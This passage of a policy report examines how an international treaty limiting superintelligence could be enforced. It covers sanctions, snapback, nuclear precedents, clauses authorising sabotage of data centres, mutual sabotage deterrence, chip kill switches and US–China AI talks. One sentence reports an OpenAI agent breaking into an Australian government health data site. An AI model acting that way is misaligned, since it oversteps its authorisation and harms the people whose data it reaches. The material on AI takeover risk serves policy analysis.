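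|---|---|---|
| Criticism, ending aid, refusing to sell chips | Lawful, unless another agreement forbids it | The same |
| Suspending treaty benefits | Lawful after a serious breach | It has none to lose |
| Countermeasures, such as freezing government assets | Lawful for a state that the breach injures | Unlawful if staying out is its only offence |
| Security Council sanctions | Lawful, if no permanent member vetoes them | The same |
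| Sabotage that destroys equipment | Probably an illegal use of force | The same |
| Military strikes | Lawful only in self-defence or with the Council's approval | The same |

A non-party therefore has more legal protection than a cheat, even if both run the same dangerous project.

### The veto, and how snapback reverses it

Sanctions need nine votes from the Security Council's 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto them, even to protect itself. The Council can act quickly when the permanent members agree. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq four days later. But it first imposed sanctions on Iran more than four years after the country's secret enrichment plant was exposed.

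Diplomats found a way around the veto, called snapback, in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The Council lifted its sanctions but agreed that they would return 30 days after any participant in the deal complained of serious non-compliance, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that vote, and none could use its veto to stop them from returning.

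An AI treaty could also use snapback, but the Council would have to approve the sanctions in advance, before anyone knew which state they would hit. Snapback might also be too slow. In the earlier example of a secret 116-day training run, other states confirmed the breach on day 70. Sanctions would take effect on day 100, leaving 16 days to persuade the government to stop the run.

### How often sanctions change policy

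*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, contains the best-known count of how often sanctions work. It scores each case from 1 to 4 for how far the target did what was asked and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplies the two scores and treats 9 or more as a success. By this measure, about a third of sanctions since the First World War succeeded. They succeeded about half the time when the demands were modest and about three times in ten when the demands were for major changes.

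In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape rechecked the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He attributed 18 to force, found no real concession in eight, excluded six as trade disputes, and found three too unclear to judge. His count lowers the success rate from 35% to 4%.

Elliott replied that Pape had asked whether sanctions can replace force, while she and her co-authors had asked whether sanctions contribute to a result. Pape's lower figure matters more for an AI treaty that relies on sanctions alone, and their higher figure matters more for one that combines sanctions with other pressure.

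Both counts leave out governments that gave in before anyone punished them. Suppose 100 governments consider a forbidden programme, and 80 drop the idea because they fear sanctions. The other 20 go ahead, and sanctions stop two of them. A historian who looked only at imposed sanctions would report a success rate of 10%, although the policy had stopped 82 of the 100. Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that something like this has happened with nuclear weapons since the late 1970s. States that depended on the United States mostly did not seek nuclear weapons, and the states that did seek them were the least vulnerable to sanctions.

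Sanctions can also limit what a government can do, even when they don't change its mind. A study of the UN's targeted sanctions, led by Thomas Biersteker, found that they forced a change of behaviour about 10% of the time but constrained the target in more than a quarter of cases. Such constraints might be more useful against an AI programme that needs imported chips than against a weapons programme that can mine its own uranium.

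### North Korea left the treaty and kept its weapons

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it gave the three months' notice required to leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect, and the 1994 deal on reactors followed.

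When that deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving immediately, arguing that only one day of its old notice remained. The other parties have never agreed whether the withdrawal was valid. The Security Council imposed no broad sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test.

Over the next 11 years the Council made the sanctions much harsher. By the end of 2017 they banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, and capped its imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year. Its recorded exports fell by about 90% between 2016 and 2018. North Korea tested six nuclear devices in all, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that it had about 50 warheads.

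North Korea withstood sanctions partly by evading them. Its ships took on oil at sea, and its hackers stole cryptocurrency, including $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, according to the FBI. China and Russia also protected it. China handles nearly all of North Korea's trade and has been reluctant to risk the collapse of a neighbour. Russia, which was buying North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine, used its veto in March 2024 to end the UN panel that reported on violations. The sanctions remain in force, and 11 countries have set up their own team to monitor them.

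A state can be hard to punish even before it has the forbidden weapon. The United States considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear site in 1994. But Seoul, the South Korean capital, is within range of North Korean artillery, so even a successful strike could have started a war that killed huge numbers of people.

Scher and colleagues cite North Korea as evidence that sanctions may not stop a state that leaves a treaty. It is an extreme case, since few governments would accept such poverty. But its leaders apparently believed that nuclear weapons kept them in power, and a government that expected superintelligence to do the same might accept similar hardship.

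### Iran, from discovery to deal

Iran joined the NPT in 1970. In August 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and inspectors found that the country had hidden nuclear work for 18 years. Iran has always denied wanting a bomb. It paused enrichment during talks with Britain, France and Germany, then resumed it. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December.

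The UN Security Council imposed four rounds of sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010. Iran kept building centrifuges, going from a few hundred in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013.

Sabotage also brought only a short delay. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while their operators saw normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that it wrecked about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. Iran replaced them within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

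American and European sanctions on oil and banking hurt Iran much more. Its oil exports roughly halved in 2012, and serious talks began the next year. Under the deal of July 2015, Iran cut its centrifuges to about 6,100, shipped out most of its enriched uranium and accepted closer inspections. The time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. The sanctions helped bring about the deal, but the United States had also dropped its demand that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether.

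In May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the nuclear deal with Iran and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits. Iran began to exceed them openly a year later. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade and enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. A government considering giving up an AI programme in return for sanctions relief would have reason to doubt that the relief would last, even if it complied.

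### Iran, from the strikes to the end of 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. American officials' estimates of how long the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months to two years.

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, and the UN sanctions on Iran returned in late September. But Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions are back in force. At a Security Council meeting in September 2026, the Russian delegation argued that the resolution behind the 2015 deal had expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council had no basis for discussing the matter, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*.

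Snapback restored UN sanctions on Iran without a vote, but it could not restore their enforcement the same way. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the Security Council had to appoint a panel of experts by consensus and failed to do so for a year. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, which 11 members supported. A week earlier, the IAEA's board had voted to refer Iran to the Council again (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). An AI treaty with automatic sanctions would also need to appoint and fund its monitors automatically.

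The strikes also left inspectors knowing much less about Iran's nuclear activities. In June 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, confidently predicted that inspections would take place (Euronews, *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'*, 2026). Five months later, Iran had still not admitted inspectors to any of the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the bombing destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, but that Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

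Iran may also have a fourth enrichment plant. It told the IAEA in 2025 about a site at Isfahan but has never let inspectors see it, and the agency is increasingly worried about it (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The inspectors don't know its exact location or whether it holds nuclear material (The National, *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, 2026). Before the strikes, other states knew roughly how much uranium Iran had and where it was. The programme is now weaker, but they can observe very little of it.

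### Did bombing Osirak slow Iraq or spur it on?

Researchers have studied Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor for more than 40 years. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the bombing in June 1981 but imposed no sanctions on Israel.

Defenders of the Osirak strike say it denied Iraq a source of plutonium, and that Iraq still had no bomb when it lost the Gulf War ten years later. Critics answer that the reactor was a poor route to a bomb, because French technicians and IAEA inspectors would probably have noticed any attempt to make plutonium there. The political scientist Dan Reiter wrote that after the attack Iraq's programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, figures based on Iraqi scientists' accounts. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to argue that the programme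 had lacked direction until the attack made it urgent and led Iraq to pursue it in secret.

The two sides are partly answering different questions, because a strike can delay a programme and also make its completion more likely. Suppose a state has a 30% chance of building a weapon by year five and will otherwise give up. A strike pushes the earliest possible date back to year ten, but makes the government more determined, which raises its chance of building a weapon to 80%. In year seven the strike looks successful, since it has cut the chance that the state has a weapon from 30% to zero. By year 12 it looks like a mistake, because the state is more likely to have a weapon than if it had not been attacked.

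Bombing doesn't always provoke a bigger effort. Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in eastern Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. Even a short delay in AI development could help if other states used the time to make the technology safer. But a bombed developer might keep copies of its models and move to smaller, hidden sites, as Iraq moved from a visible reactor to secret enrichment.

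### A treaty that would authorise force

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which no state has signed, specifies the whole range of penalties. A party accused of a breach would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and then answer it. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

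Protective Actions include hacking an AI project to sabotage it, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Any party could take them against a state or private group, inside or outside the treaty, if there were credible evidence that it was developing superintelligence or about to start. The draft sets several limits:

- Trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council should come first, except in an emergency.
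- The action must be necessary and proportionate, and must keep harm to civilians low where practical.
- The attacker may not use it to change a government, take resources or annex territory.
- It must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, as soon as security permits.
- The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards and can penalise misuse.

Other parties would promise not to retaliate against an action that met these terms.

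The case for such a clause rests on the size of the danger. If superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, no fine or embargo could make up for a completed project, and warnings about the risks will not deter a state that wrongly thinks the technology is safe. Scher and colleagues also argue that states would attack such a project with or without a treaty. With written rules, everyone would at least know what to expect, and the attackers might show more restraint.

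The legal basis for attacking a data centre is weak. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence, but a training run is not an armed attack, and a government would struggle to show that a catastrophe was imminent. The parties could not solve this by agreeing among themselves, because the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. A party might be said to have consented in advance to an attack on its own data centres, though lawyers would dispute that. A non-party would not have consented at all. Attacking a non-party is also most likely to cause escalation, and the clause against retaliation would offer the least protection there because a non-party would not have agreed to it.

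The clause could also provide a pretext for an attack, because the attacker judges the evidence itself and the review comes only afterward. People disagree about whether the United States and Britain were sincere about Iraq's weapons in 2003, but a written test of "credible evidence" would probably not have stopped them. Either of the Executive Council's two initial members, the United States and China, could also block a ruling against itself.

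*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a broader council of 15 members. The five permanent members of the Security Council would have seats but no veto, and most decisions would need only a majority. The draft makes the red line much clearer by presuming that any unauthorised training run above its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is an attempt to build superintelligence.

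A clear limit can still be set too low or too high. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Under the presumption, a state that trained a similar model would be treated as if it were trying to build a system that could destroy humanity. Few governments would bomb a data centre over that, so rivals might doubt the threat when a more dangerous training run began. A higher limit would make the threat more believable, but would let developers get closer to building such a system.

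### Making it expensive to leave

North Korea used its membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to gain technology and then withdrew. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice to withdraw from an AI treaty, instead of the NPT's three. During that year, the departing state would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still face Protective Actions after leaving.

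A state that leaves a treaty normally still owes the duties that fell due while it was a party, so demanding that it surrender its chips has a better legal footing than attacking a state that never joined. But a government that has decided to race for superintelligence would be unlikely to give up the chips it needs, and the other parties would again have to choose between sanctions and force.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger methods that their draft leaves out. Rival states could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or put important data centres in third countries that could seize them. Both methods would work without the departing state's cooperation. But every barrier to leaving makes joining riskier, especially for a government that fears its rivals will abuse their power over it.

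### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to restrain one another even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that if one state tries to build superintelligence, its rivals will threaten to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin by secretly corrupting a training run, then move on to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. The threat of sabotage would deter any state from trying.

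The idea has an advantage over every penalty that needs a vote, because a veto cannot block it. It also requires no trust or signature. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend it as a response to what states would do anyway, since they argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance. They think the right measures could make this impulse to act stabilising. The original proposal suggests, for example, that states agree on the steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

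Nuclear deterrence works by punishment after the fact. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why that would fail in a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI). In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π,

where I is the cost of striking, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used. With I = 1 and D = 100, the prize must exceed 102 if π is 50%, and 910 if π is 10%. Submarines that survive an attack keep π low and the peace intact. In the paper's model of an AGI race, the loser cannot retaliate because the winner dominates it completely. If the winner loses control of its AI, the loser shares the ruin even if it held back. Sabotage would have to deter by acting before the project succeeds, which makes timing and information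 far more important.

| What deterrence needs | Nuclear attack | Bid for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | Nobody could mistake a large attack | States have not agreed on one |
| A way to see it crossed | Satellites and radar detect missiles | Most of the evidence is inside data centres |
| A threat that works | Some weapons survive a first strike | Better security may defeat sabotage |
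| Time to respond | Retaliation can come afterwards | Sabotage must come before success |

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, makes the comparison with nuclear red lines, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering. A rival that drew the line at AI that improves itself would therefore have to decide how much of this help was too much.

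Mistakes become likely if states watch for a vague signal over a long period. If a government has a 1% chance each month of wrongly concluding that its rival has crossed the line, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years is 45%. If two governments watch each other, the chance rises to 70%. A false alarm might do little harm if it led to a failed hack, but it could start a war if it led to a missile strike.

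Critics also doubt that the threat would work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that it is not credible because neither the United States nor China could do enough damage without nuclear weapons. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) had raised similar objections, but the essay's author also worked on that commentary, so the two are not fully independent. Stuxnet supports their doubts, since it delayed a much less protected programme by only months.

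*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that deterrence by sabotage would require security at AI projects to be strong enough to keep models away from criminals and terrorists, yet weak enough for rival states to spy on the projects and sabotage them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that better security would leave missiles as the only usable threat. They add that sabotage could only slow progress temporarily, because more efficient training will eventually not need the large data centres that make good targets. They still do not reject sabotage as a deterrent, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war, and they cannot tell which danger is greater.

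It is unclear whether states would be willing to strike. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that a government that feared for its country's survival might risk nuclear escalation to stop a rival. That makes the threat of sabotage more believable, but also more dangerous if the fear is mistaken. A government that did not expect superintelligence to bring dominance would see no reason to attack, so the threat would not deter its rival.

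*Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that the current proposal does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. MIRI also published the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so it has a rival plan to promote, but that plan depends on some of the same threats. The treaty would add an agreed limit, inspectors to check it and a procedure to follow before anyone attacks.

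In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose almost the opposite of mutual vulnerability. They would make the American AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack, so that rivals would gain less from attacking. If that worked, it would lower the risk of war over AI, but it would also protect a reckless project from the sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on to stop it.

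## What if the state that refuses is the United States or China?

Most ways of enforcing a treaty depend on many states acting together against a weaker one, so they work much less well against the two countries that lead in AI.

| Tool | If the United States refuses | If China refuses |
|---|---|---|
| UN sanctions | It can veto them | It can veto them |
| Cutting off chips | Its own companies design most of them | The United States already restricts supplies, so little is left to withhold |
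| Trade restrictions | Few countries can afford to lose its market or its protection | It can withhold rare earths and other goods |
| Military force | Risks nuclear war | Risks nuclear war |
| Ending one's own restraint | China could, with about a seventh of the computing power | The United States could, with a large lead |

The last row describes reciprocity, in which each side keeps its promises because the other would otherwise break its own. It requires no vote or court, and great powers have relied on it for most of their arms agreements.

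### When reciprocity works

Suppose two powers agree to limit AI training, and either will resume as soon as it catches the other cheating. Each does better by complying when

a × t + W < b × T,

where a is what a cheater gains each month before the other side responds, t is the number of months that takes, W is the value of any lasting head start, b is what the agreement is worth each month, and T is how many months of it the cheater would lose.

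Let a = 4, b = 1 and T = 36. If the other side responds after three months and the head start is worthless, the cheater gains 12 and loses 36, so the agreement holds. If the response takes a year, the cheater gains 48 and the agreement fails. It also fails with a three-month response if the head start is worth more than 24. Inspectors can shorten the response time, t, but they can do little about the value of the head start, W, if a few months' lead in AI turns out to be decisive.

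The head start is probably worth more to the United States, which has far more chips. China's threat to resume training is therefore weaker than the American one, and China might need to make a different threat, such as restricting its rare earth exports.

### The naval limits that Japan left

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. It capped Japan's battleship tonnage at 60% of the American and British levels and limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortified bases in much of the western Pacific. The five governments scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships. A second treaty in 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

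The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspectors. Japan and Italy built cruisers at least 10% over its 10,000-ton limit, but the central agreement on battleships lasted about 14 years. A battleship took years to build, so a country that noticed a rival building one could start its own before the rival's was finished.

Reciprocity failed once Japan's leaders stopped valuing the bargain. Its navy resented the lower ratio and wanted a free hand in Asia. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, behind screens. Britain, France and the United States had signed a new treaty in 1936 whose "escalator clause" let them exceed the treaty's limits if a country outside it did. When Japan refused to disclose its plans, they raised their limit to 45,000 tons.

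In 1940 Congress voted to expand the American fleet by about 70%. Reciprocity relies on the threat of such a buildup, but this one did not bring Japan back to the naval treaty limits. Japanese leaders saw that they would soon fall far behind, which was one reason they attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. A leading state's threat to outbuild a rival may deter a breach, but carrying it out can persuade the rival to fight while it still has a chance.

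### The missile treaty that ended in 2019

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each sent inspectors to the other's territory to confirm this. The inspections ended in 2001, as planned.

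In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. American officials said the tests had begun in about 2008. They said Russia had tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some missiles, and at shorter range from a mobile one. Russia denied the breach and made its own accusations, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles.

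The United States tried a limited form of reciprocity in 2017, when it began research on a missile of its own. The treaty allowed research but not testing. Russia did not give up the 9M729. Both countries suspended the treaty in February 2019, and it ended on 2 August. The United States tested a previously banned type of missile 16 days later.

The threat to leave was weak because Russia had complained about the treaty for years. Many Americans had complained too, because China was not a party to it and had built hundreds of missiles in the range it banned. The treaty achieved a great deal in its first two decades, but it became less valuable to both sides as countries outside it armed themselves. An AI agreement between two powers could lose its value in the same way, and much sooner.

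### A US–China agreement that others join

Scher and colleagues try to solve this problem by having the United States and China lead a coalition that expands to include as many states as possible. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up.

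The proposed treaty would ban large AI training runs and monitor smaller ones, down to 10²² FLOP. Its drafters expect most countries to join once they understand the risks. Members would get security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, while countries that refused would face sanctions. This seems plausible for countries that buy their chips from the United States or China. But these incentives would do nothing if one of those two powers changed its mind. For that case, the draft relies on each power watching the other with its own intelligence services.

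Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, under their proposal, the United States would give up its lead, verification could leak secrets, and financial markets would suffer. They also admit that the political will for it does not exist yet.

### Switching off each other's chips

A leading state would have less to gain from cheating if its rival could disable its chips remotely, and no vote could block that response. Scher and colleagues mention switches that could do this but leave them out of their draft.

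By the earlier estimates of each country's computing power, putting switches on a million H100s in each would expose about 8% of American capacity and nearly 60% of China's. The two sides would therefore have to agree on equal shares instead of equal numbers, and China might then object that the United States kept more chips without switches. Neither country would gain much protection if the other had a large hidden stock of chips.

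Switches could also tempt a government to strike first. If it could disable its rival's chips and keep its own running, it might do so in a crisis, or on the day it planned to break the agreement. Engineers could reduce the temptation by linking the two systems, so that a government that shut down its rival's chips would also shut down its own. Aarne and Petrie's device with two security processors could be a starting point, but nobody has built it. If the systems were linked, a fault or a hacker could also stop hospitals and banks in both countries.

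Placing data centres in third countries that could seize them would not require new hardware. But the host would need to withstand pressure from the owner, and the data centres might be attacked, as Iran has attacked those in the Gulf.

### Costly signals of restraint

A leading power that won't stop developing AI could still try to convince other states that it won't use it to destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States might do this. Its argument starts from the rival's uncertainty, which means partial reassurance can be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose China sees a 50% chance that AI can bring decisive military dominance, a 60% chance that the United States would get there first, and an 80% chance that it would then threaten China's survival. The combined chance is 24%. If China would attack at anything above 20%, lowering the last figure to 60% would bring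 the total to 18% and avoid a war.

Any government can say it will show restraint, so to be credible it has to risk or accept a loss. It can "tie its hands" with a public promise that would damage its reputation if it broke it, or it can accept a loss immediately, for example by giving up equipment. But an aggressive government might do the same if it expected a large enough reward for the deception. If pretending means losing 10 for a 5% chance of a prize worth 1,000, the expected reward is 50, so accepting the loss isn't evidence of restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls this the power shift problem. A loss that looks large today may be trivial compared with what advanced AI could bring.

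Intentions can also change. A sincere promise from one president is little guide to what the next will do. In 2018, for example, Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal that Barack Obama's administration had made with Iran. The paper therefore also considers "foreclosure guarantees", which would make an attack on rivals very difficult or impossible even for a government that wanted one. These would be more convincing, but the strongest versions depend on technology that does not exist.

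Unilateral restraint had mixed results during the Cold War. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, without a treaty. Gorbachev wanted to cut his arsenal anyway and could see American weapons leaving Europe. But after President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union expanded its secret programme. Soviet officials in the 1970s apparently doubted that the American programme had ended.

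### Could middle powers force the issue?

Countries that lead in neither chips nor models still supply things the leaders need. These include ASML's machines, the German mirrors inside them, South Korean memory, and the light-sensitive chemicals, mostly from Japan, that chip factories use. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such countries form a coalition without waiting for the superpowers. Members would renounce superintelligence, restrict trade with states that pursued it, and increase the pressure as the coalition grew. At Davos in January 2026, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, argued more broadly that middle powers should act together, including on AI, though he did not propose a ban.

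Starting such a coalition is the hard part. Suppose the United States would change course after losing 12 units of trade. If each member's restrictions cost the United States 1 unit and American retaliation costs each member 2, the first 11 members would lose trade without changing American policy. A treaty could avoid this by taking effect only when enough countries had ratified it, as the Montreal Protocol did.

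Recent behaviour gives little reason to expect such firmness. In June 2025 Canada cancelled its tax on digital services two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. The countries with the most leverage over Washington have so far mostly used it to support American policy. The Netherlands has restricted ASML's exports to China at American urging, and Japan and South Korea joined Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on AI supply chains, in December 2025. When a reporter asked about a supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine countries in November 2026, China's foreign ministry spokesperson answered that AI should not be the business of closed and exclusive circles (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

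Middle powers may do better with a smaller demand, such as a common testing rule for models sold in their markets. The Finnish and Norwegian call for outside testing attracted support from about 20 governments, and a common rule would cost far less to maintain than a trade war.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2023 the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, and they met in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judged the results modest. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the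 American government changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

The Trump administration showed little interest in AI talks with China until Anthropic unveiled its Mythos model in 2026. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that alarm in Washington and Beijing led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel. In May, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue between their governments. They held the first session in September as part of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Expectations had been low. One consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* thought the two sides might try to define a frontier AI model.

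Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold another round of talks in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American proposal left out chip export controls. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

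EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A government also can't report an incident that its companies have not noticed. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data site. OpenAI found out in August and told Australia on 10 September, according to Chinese state television (央视新闻, *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*, 2026).

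Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on renting chips took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Five days after the meeting, Abiri proposed in a Caixin commentary that the next topic should be what developers must do before releasing a system (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026). The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

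These are political understandings. They do not limit what either country may train, and they give neither a way to check on the other.

### Would either power accept inspectors?

Besides Trump's speech at the UN, sceptics can cite both countries' records on arms control. When the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law in 1998 that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. China refused to join American and Russian nuclear arms talks in 2020, and in July 2024 it suspended its own nuclear talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan. If neither country fully accepts inspection of older weapons, it is hard to see why either would let inspectors into the data centres it expects its future power to depend on.

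The counterargument is that the two countries' interests change when both fear the same thing. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told CCTV News that the United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate to prevent nuclear war because neither wanted one, and that no country wants AI to take over. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that practical cooperation can exist alongside competition. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy gives two examples of shared danger: an AI-enabled cyber incident that one side mistakes for a deliberate attack, and small groups that use AI to make biological weapons.

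History supports part of this reply. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline within eight months. But the Soviet Union, which had long regarded foreign inspectors as spies, did not accept them at its missile sites until the INF Treaty, 25 years after the crisis. The danger was not new by then. The main change was that the Soviet Union had a leader who wanted to cut military spending and reform the country. Similarly, the alarm over Mythos has led to an alert channel within months but not to inspections.

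It also matters whose AI a government fears. Bessent told CNBC that America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government that sees its rival's AI as the danger has a reason to race, however frightened it is, and has a reason to accept inspectors only if it also fears its own AI.
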